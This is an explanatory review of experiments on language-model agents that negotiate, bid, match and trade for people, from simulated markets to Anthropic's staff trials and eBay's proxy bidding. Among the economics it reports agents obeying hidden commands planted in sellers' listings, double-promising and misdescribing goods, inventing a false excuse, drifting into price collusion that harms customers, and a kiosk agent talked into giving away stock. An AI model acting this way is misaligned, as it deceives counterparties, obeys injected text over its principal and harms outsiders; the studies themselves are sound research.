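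A concern for fairness can't explain why buyers pay nearly their full limit, because an even split would have scored 0.5, but it may explain some of what Liang and Xu found. When the buyer was impatient and the seller patient, the buyer should in theory have received about 13% of the surplus, but received 40%. When the positions were reversed, it should have received 91%, but received 71%. All nine models moved the result toward an even split. Some principals would approve of that, and others would object that their agent gave away an advantage. But the researchers had told the agents only to maximise profit, so any generosity came from the model and not from the person it represented.

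An agent that holds firm can also lose the deal for its principal. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes a scheduling experiment in which one agent tried to persuade another to accept the first agent's favourite time. GPT-5.4 mini gave in 62% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in less than 1% of the time and usually offered a compromise, but 62% of its negotiations ended with no meeting, compared with 19% for GPT-5.4 mini. When the first agent lied instead, Claude gave in 53% of the time. A principal with a crowded week might prefer Claude's firmness, but GPT-5.4 mini would have better served someone who needed the meeting to happen.

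## Simulated markets: how rules change what language-model agents achieve

Agents that negotiate by conversation may fail to agree, or may reach an agreement that suits only the more stubborn side. A central procedure could do part of this work by collecting each agent's preferences and calculating the result. Researchers can test how much this helps in simulated markets, where they can change the rules while keeping the models and preferences the same.

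### Matching by procedure instead of conversation

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, agents matched five job seekers with five companies, each with one vacancy. The study repeated the test with school and nursery places. One of the rules it tested was deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley devised in 1962. Each job seeker first applies to their favourite company. Each company keeps the applicant it likes best, unless someone it prefers applies later, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to the next company on their lists.

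Suppose Kim, Leo and Maya want work, and a bakery, a garage and a hotel each need one person. The hotel would take any of them. The other preferences are as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Garage | Bakery | Hotel |
| Leo | Bakery | Garage | Hotel |
| Maya | Bakery | Garage | Hotel |
| Bakery | Kim | Maya | Leo |
| Garage | Leo | Kim | Maya |

The procedure then runs like this:

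1. Kim applies to the garage, while Leo and Maya apply to the bakery. The bakery keeps Maya and rejects Leo.
2. Leo applies to the garage, which prefers him to Kim and drops her.
3. Kim applies to the bakery, which prefers her to Maya and drops Maya.
4. Maya applies to the garage, which keeps Leo, so she goes to the hotel.

This result is stable, which means no job seeker and employer would both rather have each other than what they have now. Maya would prefer the bakery, for example, but the bakery prefers Kim. The rule is also strategyproof for the job seekers, meaning they can't gain by lying about their preferences, though employers sometimes can.

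Stability has a cost. Kim and Leo would both like to swap jobs, since she wants the garage and he wants the bakery. But the bakery would then have Leo, and it and Maya would prefer each other. The study compared deferred acceptance with four rules that don't guarantee stability:

- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance cancels applications that block someone else and then fail anyway. Maya's application to the bakery is one of these. Without it, Kim gets the garage, Leo gets the bakery, and Maya is no worse off.
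- Top trading cycles treats each employer's favourite applicant as the owner of its job and lets the owners trade. Kim owns the bakery job and Leo owns the garage job, so they swap.
- The Boston mechanism, once used for the city's schools, makes every acceptance final. The bakery hires Maya and the garage hires Kim before Leo can apply there, so he gets the hotel. If Leo pretended to like the garage best, he would get it and Kim would end up at the hotel.
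- A random serial dictatorship lets people choose in random order and ignores the employers' preferences.

The agents ran on either Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.2 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the free-negotiation markets, they could talk, apply for jobs and accept applicants for up to 30 rounds. The study ran 100 trials for each combination of rule, setting, preferences and model.

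Deferred acceptance gave a stable result in at least 86% of trials under every combination. Free negotiation never did so in more than 60% of trials when agents were paired at random for each conversation. When job seekers chose whom to talk to, the rate was usually below 70%, although it reached 99% or 100% in three cases.

The study measured welfare by checking whether any job seeker could have done better without another doing worse. No such improvement was possible in at least 99% of trials under a random serial dictatorship, compared with at most 46% under free negotiation with random partners.

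Part of this advantage is built in, because deferred acceptance always gives a stable result if the job seekers report their true preferences. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether they do. In two of the markets, the study compared agents with people from an earlier laboratory experiment. Under deferred acceptance, agents were honest 95% of the time and people about 55%. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, where lying can occasionally help, agents were honest 87% of the time and people about 70%. Agents lied much more under the Boston mechanism, and lying often got them a better place.

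The agents' honesty therefore followed the incentives more closely than people's did, but not perfectly. Gemini was typically honest only 70% to 90% of the time under top trading cycles, where lying never helps, perhaps because the procedure is hard to follow. GPT-5.2 lied more when its instructions described a job market than when they described school admissions, though the underlying problem was the same.

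Some agents also named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although their instructions mentioned neither. They may have recalled the strategy from textbooks. If so, they might be less honest under a strategyproof rule that nobody has written about.

### Checking the messages

A central procedure works only if everyone agrees to use it. For ordinary bargaining, Albayaydh and Zhao tried a lighter remedy, a program that checks each message before it reaches the other agent. It sends back any offer that comes out of turn or allocates more than is available. If an offer is worse for the sender than its previous offer, the program delivers it with a warning.

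In the main test, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the goods at 2 points and 1 point a unit, and the other had the opposite values. If each took all of the good it preferred, they would get the maximum of 400 points in total. Splitting both goods evenly would give them 300, or 75% of the maximum. The table shows the average share of the maximum that two small models from Meta reached when they made a deal.

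| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

In free conversation, both models did little better than an even split. The fixed format closed about a third of the remaining gap for Llama 4 Scout, and checking brought no further gain. For the smaller model, checking raised the average by 2.4 points, which could be chance with only 30 negotiations per condition. Checking did make results more consistent from one negotiation to the next. The program could hardly have done more, because an even split breaks no rule and the program doesn't look for better trades.

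Albayaydh and Zhao also ran second-price auctions with three bidders who valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. With both models, the bidder who valued it at 90 won all 30 auctions. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time. The smaller model's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, and only one was exact. These errors did no harm here, but a low bid could have lost the item to a closer rival. An operator who checked only whether the right bidder won would have missed the problem.

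An auction's format can make truthful bidding easier. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that language models bid closer to what theory predicts when the best strategy was easier to recognise. A bidder in a rising-price auction only has to decide whether to stay in at the current price, while a bidder in a sealed second-price auction has to work out why a lower bid would not reduce what it pays.

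### Bidding for work

In the auction experiments, researchers told each bidder what the item was worth to it. An agent that bids for work has to estimate its chance of success and how much computing the attempt will need. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models for these estimates on 93 programming tasks and compared them with the models' actual results.

The models succeeded at similar rates, between 75% and 81%, but their average forecasts of success ranged from 61% to 93%. They also underestimated how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) they would use. Gemini 3 Pro Preview forecast about 1,800 tokens per task but used about 56,000.

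Fradkin and Krishnan turned each forecast into a bid. In their simulation, a model receives payment only if it succeeds, and it loses $2 if it fails. If it believes its chance of success is *p*, the lowest payment it should accept is

bid = (computing cost + $2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

The buyer has a secret maximum price, drawn at random between $0 and $1. A model that bids less than this gets the work and is paid the buyer's maximum, so honest bidding is its best strategy, as in a second-price auction.

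Gemini's average forecast of 93% corresponds to a bid of about $0.15, ignoring computing costs. GPT-5.2's forecast of 63% corresponds to about $1.16, which is more than any buyer would pay. Yet both models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks, which would justify a bid of about $0.48. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $0.006 per task, but could have earned $0.385 if it had known in advance which tasks it would complete.

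Although the rule rewarded honesty, work was still misallocated because the models misjudged their chances of success. Fradkin and Krishnan tried to correct this by showing each model a summary of its past results. The average forecast rose from 73% to 81%, close to the actual success rate of 79%, but average profits hardly changed, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. To bid well, a model has to predict which tasks it will fail, and a general record of success helps little with that.

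They also had the six models bid for the chance to solve 50 of the tasks. The models solved 29 in one run and 23 in a repeat under nominally identical conditions. When another model assigned the work centrally, they solved 27. With so much variation between runs, the experiment can't show whether bidding or central assignment works better.

### Search and the first offer

An agent that is shopping for someone has to find suitable sellers before it can choose among them. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one. The researchers calculated the customer's gain as

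utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it didn't. They set the value at twice the average price. A customer whose meal costs $20 on average would therefore gain $22 by getting it for $18, but would lose $18 if the restaurant had no outdoor seating.

When the marketplace gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gains for customers. Customers gained less when the agents had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results reduced their gains further. In the restaurant market, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them, but this didn't lead to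 better choices.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents did worse with long lists partly because they tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and market, agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. The researchers estimate that being first gave an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, since it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

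A customer loses nothing by taking the first offer if the others are no better. But if agents routinely ignore later offers, businesses will gain more by replying quickly than by cutting prices or improving what they sell. A marketplace could prevent this by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them together, much as deferred acceptance keeps early applications provisional. Agents would still have to compare the offers sensibly. Given three identical restaurants, the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third on the list 57% of the time.

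Some businesses in the simulation also cheated by adding false awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden commands often diverted every payment to the cheating business. All these models are now old, but the difference between them suggests that a marketplace can't rely on customers' agents to detect fraud if customers choose which models to use.

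### Trade between strangers

Private sellers may not have the goods they advertise. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents, using items and prices from real eBay listings. After 30 simulated days, the researchers copied each market and put a different model in charge of the same 20 agents in each copy for another week. They gave those agents ordinary instructions, sales targets with deadlines, or orders to exploit other traders.

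The ordinary instructions told agents to sell only what they owned and to describe it truthfully, but all five models tested tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. GPT-5.5, for example, promised its only tablet to two people. Targets and deadlines raised the number of these attempts from 71 to 107, although the instructions did not ask agents to break rules.

When tested sellers had ordinary instructions, 15% of the deals they agreed to went through on the platform even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. When they were told to exploit others, 33% did. The models differed greatly in how far they obeyed these orders. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 14% to 55%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 13% to 16%.

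Better rules could prevent some of this whichever model people use. The simulated platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, because people who arrange sales by message often have no system for doing so. A platform that reserved items could stop sellers from promising the same tablet twice.

Inspection before payment could also make fraud less profitable. Telling the tested agents to exploit others raised their average weekly earnings from $20 to $33, mostly through sales of goods they never had. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the earnings as if every buyer who inspected an item had noticed any problem and refused to pay. Average earnings would have been $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to exploit others. An actual rule would work less well, because real buyers would miss some faults and the platform offered no inspection for goods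 sent by post.

Other common remedies can backfire. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which 25 agents hired one another for tasks such as data analysis and document editing. The hiring agent looked at the finished work and then decided how much to pay, from half the price to the full price. Hiring agents underpaid for 14% of adequate work. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce payment problems. A record of past payments seemed more useful, since agents that had paid more fairly tended to end up richer.

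Liu and colleagues made the market more transparent by letting agents see which family of models they were dealing with. Trade between families fell sharply, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved. When the researchers made competition tougher by replacing the poorest agents six times as fast, both quality and wealth fell.

### How the simulated population affects the results

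In a simulation, researchers can isolate the effect of a single change. Wang and colleagues restarted the same market from the same day, with the same goods and reputations, and changed only the tested agents' instructions or model. Nobody could restart a real marketplace this way. But the results depended on the other 80 agents, which all ran on one model.

In the original market run entirely by GPT-5.5, the most common failure that ran its full course was promising one item to several buyers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was confirming a deal before inspection or delivery, and with GPT-5.4 mini, it was sharing personal details or moving the dealings off the platform. In the DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini markets, deadline pressure on the tested agents added about ten percentage points to the share of their purchases that involved a misdescribed, missing or double-promised item. That share did not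 rise in the GPT-5.5 market.

When a market is filled with copies of one model, the agents also make similar mistakes. If they all take the first offer, the fastest business wins nearly all the customers, whereas a mix of agents would leave some customers for slower businesses with better offers. Shared mistakes may still be realistic if most people end up using a few popular models. Hadfield and Koh's result about market prices applies only when agents' errors are independent, so a market dominated by one model could go wrong even if each agent is fairly accurate.

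Customers in the Magentic Marketplace have invented preferences, which makes the agents' task easier in some ways and harder in others. Each customer has a complete list of requirements from the start and never changes their mind on seeing the goods. Language models also wrote the requests and the business descriptions, which probably makes both easier for language models to understand. But a purchase is worthless if even one required feature is missing. A real customer who wanted to eat outdoors might happily eat indoors for a few dollars less, so the simulation probably exaggerates how much an imperfect match matters.

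### When loyal agents harm outsiders

Even in a market without fraud, delegates can serve their principals well at the expense of people they do not represent. In the earlier example about managers' pay, two competing firms each sell 10 units at $30 and earn $100 when each delegate maximises its own firm's profit. If each delegate cuts production to 7.5 units, the price rises to $35 and each firm earns $112.50.

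The firms gain $25 between them, but their customers lose $87.50. The customers lose $75 by paying $5 more for each of the 15 units they still buy, and $12.50 by giving up purchases that are no longer worthwhile.

The delegates don't have to agree to do this. While one firm holds back, the other could make 11.25 units and earn about $127, $14 more than before. But if its rival responded by returning to 10 units, both would soon be back to earning $100, which is $12.50 less per period than when both held back. The extra $14 would be gone after two periods. A delegate that looks ahead may therefore keep prices high simply because this is best for its principal.

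Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models reach prices above the competitive level quickly and without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. Later the same year, Lin and colleagues reported in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* that agents selling several goods can instead divide the market, each concentrating on different goods.

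This kind of harm is hard to detect by examining one delegate at a time, because each may have innocent instructions, tell no lies and earn its principal a good profit. Experiments that Aggarwal and colleagues cite suggest that the market's rules can make high prices easier or harder to sustain, since learning agents colluded in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. However, a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may have little reason to adopt rules that lower prices.

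### Equal budgets for unequal agents

Markets also favour people with more money and better agents. To counter this, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would spend in auctions for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority in a queue. An agent could also give way to another in return for credits and spend them later on something its user cares about more.

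The proposal builds on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's "envy test" for judging a division of resources. A division passes if nobody would rather have someone else's share, including any money left over. Suppose Kim and Leo have 100 credits each and their agents bid for two holiday flats. Kim gets the one by the beach for 70 credits and Leo gets the one in town for 40. Leo could have had the beach flat by bidding slightly more than 70. If his agent understood his wishes and bid well, he must prefer the town flat and his remaining 60 credits to the beach flat and Kim's remaining 30.

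The argument fails if Leo's agent doesn't know how much he likes the beach. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets may not produce fair results, because a more capable agent can bid more skilfully and make better use of what it buys. The MarketBench results suggest that this problem is serious, since Gemini won about 16 times as many auctions as GPT-5.2 even though the two were equally successful at the work.

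Other objections concern fairness itself. The auctions would ignore the preferences of people who have no agent or don't want one. Making a division fair can also reduce its total value. Tomašev and colleagues note that ideas of fairness differ between cultures. The economist Amartya Sen objected to theories of equal resources in general because people differ in what they can achieve with the same resources. Someone with a disability, for example, might need more help from an agent than other users to manage the same daily tasks. Dworkin added an insurance scheme to his theory for such cases, and a system of equal credits would need something similar.

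The budgets would also become unequal if users could buy more credits with ordinary money. Some exchange between the two currencies seems unavoidable, since agents will have to deal with ordinary businesses. Tomašev and colleagues want regulators to control this exchange, partly to stop a crash among fast-trading agents from spreading to the rest of the economy.

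## Trials in which agents traded for real people

In a few trials, agents have negotiated for real people instead of simulated customers, and in some of those trials the people took the goods home.

### Kasbah, an agent market from 1996

Selling through classified ads takes time because buyers and sellers have to find each other and then haggle. *Kasbah*, by Chavez and Maes of MIT's Media Lab, described a website where software agents would do both. The lab tried out a simplified version on 171 guests from industry at a symposium on 30 October 1996.

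Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues report in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace* that each guest received three objects and 50 "bits" of play money. The market had nine kinds of goods, such as mugs, cameras and watches. The money had value because anyone with 70 bits at the end of the day could buy a bottle of wine.

To create an agent, a guest went to a kiosk and chose a good, an opening price, a limit and one of three strategies. The strategy determined how the agent moved from its opening price to its limit, which every agent reached at 5 p.m. An "anxious" agent moved at a steady rate, a "cool-headed" one started more slowly, and a "frugal" buyer or "greedy" seller held out longest. If a seller opened at 60 bits with a limit of 30, an anxious agent would ask for 45 halfway to the deadline and a greedy one for about 56.

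The agents could send only two kinds of message: requests for another agent's current price and binding offers. On its turn, an agent looked for the best price on the other side of the market and accepted that price if it was better than its own. Suppose a seller's agent was asking for 40 bits when a new buyer's agent arrived, willing to pay 45. They would trade at 45 if the seller's agent acted first and at 40 if the buyer's did.

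Over six hours, 510 of the 625 agents made a deal, for a total of about 255 trades. Some late trades involved agents that the organisers had added to distribute leftover goods. The organisers also kept spare goods and money on hand, so a guest whose trading partner didn't turn up could still complete the deal.

Most guests chose the anxious strategy. As one would expect, anxious agents were more likely than frugal ones to buy a mug (90% compared with 65%) but paid more on average (about 45 bits compared with about 25). For most other goods, however, frugal agents were the most likely to make a deal. Chavez and colleagues suspect this happened because guests kept intervening. The average guest changed or deleted agents 6.5 times, so many people were partly haggling by hand. Guests also picked their own strategies and prices, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the strategy.

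Two problems were unrelated to bargaining skill. Some guests bought more than they could pay for, partly because each agent had a spending limit but no information about what its owner's other agents were spending. For example, a guest with 50 bits could have two agents that were each allowed to spend 40. Someone also spread a false rumour that everyone would get a free watch. Guests rushed to change the prices in their watch-buying agents, the agents followed the new instructions, and the price of watches collapsed until the organisers' correction spread.

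Guests liked the market, and some skipped talks to follow their agents. They also had little trouble understanding what the agents were doing. In earlier tests, people had been uncomfortable letting an agent buy or sell if its behaviour was complex and hard to predict, so the lab had made the agents simpler. Chavez and colleagues concluded that people's trust would limit such agents more than the technology would. *Kasbah@MIT* (Smith, 1998), a master's thesis, describes a later version for the whole university.

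### Project Deal

The agents in Anthropic's trial in December 2025 were much less predictable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a second-hand market for its staff. The company's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 employees in San Francisco took part, each with a budget of $100, which they later received as a gift card adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for an agent, also running on Claude. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, which the company uses for messaging. The only protocol was that they took turns. The people they represented could not intervene or approve deals, an arrangement Anthropic says it would not recommend outside an experiment.

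In one negotiation, a seller's agent suggested about $75 for an old folding bike. The buyer's agent pointed to the worn tyres and a faulty latch and offered $55, and they settled on $65. From more than 500 listings, the agents struck 186 deals in the real market, for a total of just over $4,000. People then met to hand over the goods.

Most participants said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. These participants had volunteered to let AI trade for them, though, and nobody actually asked them to pay. Still, the market worked well enough for people to trade real belongings through agents that relied on short interviews.

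Some mistakes came from gaps in the interviews. One man's agent judged his taste correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, apparently because nobody had told it about the first. Agents also made things up. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a person chatting online. The false excuse did no harm, but a false claim about the condition of a used car would matter.

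### The same belongings with a weaker agent

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same interviews. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four versions, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and participants did not learn which it was until they had completed a survey about all four.

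With this design, researchers can compare how the same person did with each model. In the table, the *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Outcome | Difference when Opus represented the person | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
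| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price differences are small in dollars but not relative to typical prices, since half of all items sold for $12 or less and the average price was about $20. The gap was wide for some items. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after opening at $60 and letting interested buyers bid against each other. A Haiku agent opened at $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The same buyer paid $65 for the folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

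Anthropic could compare prices only for items that sold more than once, and the agents themselves chose whom to deal with. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of the $2.68 reflects better searching rather than harder bargaining, though the seller benefits either way. Opus agents may also have taken some of their two extra deals from people with Haiku, in which case upgrading everyone would not give everyone two more deals.

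Instructions seemed to matter less. Some people asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others told them to negotiate hard and open low. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining. These instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, what sellers received or what buyers paid. The agents weren't simply ignoring their instructions. One man asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it haggled in that voice throughout.

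Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the remaining difference of about $1 could have been chance. The adjustment is debatable because a high asking price, though it may mean that the item is better, is also an instruction to the agent. If higher asking prices led to higher sale prices, then at least one kind of instruction worked.

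### Why people did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the deal was fair to both sides and 1 and 7 meant it was unfair to one side or the other. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

However, a fairness rating is a poor test of how well an agent represents someone. Both $38 and $65 can seem reasonable for a broken bike, and a person who finds a price fair might still have been able to get a better one. An average near the middle of this scale can also hide opposing complaints.

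The better test is how people ranked their results from each version of the market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the result with Opus and 11 preferred the result with Haiku, the weaker agent. With so few people, the difference would be statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. The survey therefore can't rule out that people notice a small difference between the agents.

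One reason is probably that the versions gave people different things. A person who paid a few dollars too much for a snowboard may well prefer it to a pile of books at a good price. The loss was also easy to miss. Each person took part in about five deals in the real market, so at roughly $2.50 a deal, a weaker agent would have cost them about $14 in total, not counting the deals it failed to make.

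These participants saw the results of all four versions, which is more than anyone would see in ordinary life. If Ana's delegate sells her bicycle for $230, she knows that the price is above her limit of $200, but she can't know that another model would have got $260. Kasbah's guests could compare prices more easily because large screens showed what everyone was paying for the same few goods. Someone who had paid 45 bits for a mug could see whether others were paying 25. A marketplace could publish comparable prices for standard goods, but second-hand belongings often have no close equivalent.

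### Project Swap and the cost of not knowing

The duplicate snowboard came from missing information and the $38 bike from weak bargaining. Both failures leave the person worse off, but they need different remedies. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled trial that helps to distinguish them.

Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away. Each talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, then sent an agent to trade with other people's agents for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could check the agents against their rankings.

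From the chat alone, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but in Soumalias and colleagues' simulated course assignments, similar accuracy brought students only a small gain.

With both rankings, researchers can divide a disappointing result into the loss from misunderstanding the person and the loss from trading badly. Suppose a reader would give a thriller 9 points, a history 6 and a cookbook 4, and her agent could get any of the three. The agent wrongly believes that she would like the history best, but comes back with the cookbook. Perfect trading on the agent's beliefs would have brought her the history, so the misunderstanding lost her 9 − 6 = 3 points, and the bad trading lost her another 6 − 4 = 2.

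In Project Swap, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the participants. A longer interview might therefore have helped these readers more than a better negotiator. Negotiating skill could matter more where tastes are simple and money is at stake. Ana only wants a good price for her bicycle, so her delegate is unlikely to misunderstand her and has a lot to bargain over.

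Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, without exchanging the books again. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The reruns are stronger evidence for this than Project Deal, where people chose their own instructions and those who asked for aggressive bargaining may have differed in other ways. But the reruns depend on what people said about books beforehand, and a person may enjoy a book she ranked low.

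### When people write the instructions themselves

An academic experiment reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created $4,000 of surplus.

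Each participant wrote instructions for a buyer agent and a seller agent, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting them. The agents then bargained with other participants' agents. At a price of $20,500, the seller would gain $2,500 and the buyer $1,500. If the agents failed to agree, both sides got nothing. Participants earned a bonus equal to a thousandth of their two agents' average gain, so someone whose agents won half the $4,000 surplus in both roles received $2.

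Results varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. Everyone had the same goal, so different goals could not explain this variation. If a language model is a neutral tool, results should have varied little beyond the randomness that a model shows even with identical instructions. *Agentic Interactions* also tested agents against many counterparties, so it could trace differences back to the people who had written the instructions. Who designed an agent mattered as much as the information the two sides shared, and often more.

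The participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes. Embeddings of their prompts, which are numerical summaries of the text, explained 63%. The wording therefore seems to have contained much information about outcomes that the writer's characteristics did not. Using a better model made little difference.

Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. According to notes from a talk on the study, also titled *Agentic Interactions*, poor instructions set strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price, while good ones gave the agent much richer guidance.

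A buyer who tells an agent never to go above $20,000 will lose the car if the seller holds out for $21,000, even though buying at that price would still save $1,000. But strict limits also keep an agent from spending too much, so it is probably best to set them at the true reservation value and use the rest of the instructions to explain how to bargain.

### Comparing the model with the instructions

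Anthropic acknowledges that Project Deal is in some tension with the car experiment. Who wrote the instructions may partly explain this. In Project Deal, Claude asked people questions and Anthropic built the prompt from their answers, so being bad at writing prompts would hardly have hurt anyone. In the car experiment, people had to write a whole strategy themselves, so their skill could make a large difference.

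The two studies also measured instructions differently. Anthropic's main test compared people who had asked for aggressive bargaining with those who had not. This ignores most of what a prompt can contain, and aggression alone may not be an effective strategy. Imas and colleagues analyzed the full text of the instructions. The choice of models differed too. Anthropic deliberately compared its frontier model with its smallest one, and a contest between two similar models would make the choice of model look less important.

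Liang and Xu classify such experiments by whether the principal, the prompt or the company that supplies the model varies. Each matters more when people differ more in that respect. The MIT negotiation contest used the same model for thousands of pairings between agents with differently worded prompts, so it could show that wording mattered but not whether the choice of model did.

If this is right, a product's design affects which inequality its users face. A service that interviews people and writes their instructions for them could protect those with little machine fluency, but its customers would still be at a disadvantage if others could afford a better model. A service that gives everyone the same model and an empty text box would remove differences in model quality among its users but leave those with little machine fluency unprotected.

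The trials also differ in how much people could do once trading had started. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on group negotiation, distinguishes three roles for an agent. An advisor proposes a move that the person can veto, a coach criticises the person's own proposal before it goes ahead, and a delegate acts alone. Project Deal used pure delegates. Kasbah's agents also closed deals alone, but guests could adjust them all day and evidently wanted to. People in the car experiment could rehearse but not intervene. Someone who can watch and correct an agent has a chance to make up for poor instructions, which may be another reason wording mattered so much when people could not intervene.

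### Friendly markets and small sums

The participants in Anthropic's markets were colleagues who would see each other again. One asked his agent to be generous because he wanted coworkers to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. Most people selling to strangers online don't have this concern. People who work at an AI company are also likely to be unusually comfortable with agents, and probably better than most at telling one what they want.

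Hardly anyone in Project Deal was trying to cheat. Anthropic says it did not make the trial especially competitive or adversarial, and it warns that businesses might learn to exploit agents' attention or hide commands in their messages. Another Anthropic trial gives some idea of how an agent can fare under pressure that nobody applied in Project Deal. *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money*, by Tangermann, reports that Claude ran a vending kiosk in the offices of *The Wall Street Journal* with a starting balance of $1,000. Journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The journalists were testing the kiosk for fun, and it was dealing with people instead of other agents, so its losses don't predict how often an ordinary delegate would fail.

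Anthropic also has a stake in the result, because it sells models and benefits from a finding that better ones get better deals. It published its statistical methods and some embarrassing mistakes, which counts in its favour. But both of its markets used only Claude models, so they don't show how Claude would fare against a competitor's agent. Imas and colleagues, who work at universities, found little difference between models.

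The small sums make it risky to apply the results to larger purchases. In Project Deal, Opus sellers got more than Haiku sellers, by about 13% of the average price. On a $20,000 car, 13% would be $2,600. But people spending that much would probably check their agent's work and look up other prices. In the car experiment, where the imagined price was that high, switching to a better model hardly changed the outcome.

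## Agents already bidding, buying and negotiating for others

Commercial software has been bidding people's own money on their behalf since the 1990s. Its users have years to learn what works and change their tactics, which they cannot do in a one-day trial. But the companies that run it seldom assign users to different versions at random and publish the results.

### eBay's proxy bidder

A bidder on eBay enters the most they would pay for an item, and the site's software bids for them, bidding only one small step above the next-highest bid. Suppose Ben enters $300 for a bicycle, the highest limit anyone else has entered is $240, and the step is $5. Ben wins and pays $245.

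This looks like a second-price auction, where Ben does best by stating his true limit. In 1999 eBay advised bidders to do that early in the auction and let the software bid for them. Many instead waited until the last seconds to bid, a practice known as sniping.

*Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) explains why sniping can be sensible. Bidders on eBay can see the current price and react to it, unlike in a sealed-bid auction. Suppose Ben's only rival would pay up to $280, but she enters $150 and raises her bid whenever she loses the lead. If Ben enters $300 early, she goes up to $280 and he pays $285. If he enters it with five seconds left, she has no time to react and he pays $155.

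Experts also wait because an early bid from an antiques dealer, for example, signals to everyone that the piece is valuable. One bidder told Roth and Ockenfels that by bidding early, "you have authenticated the item for free".

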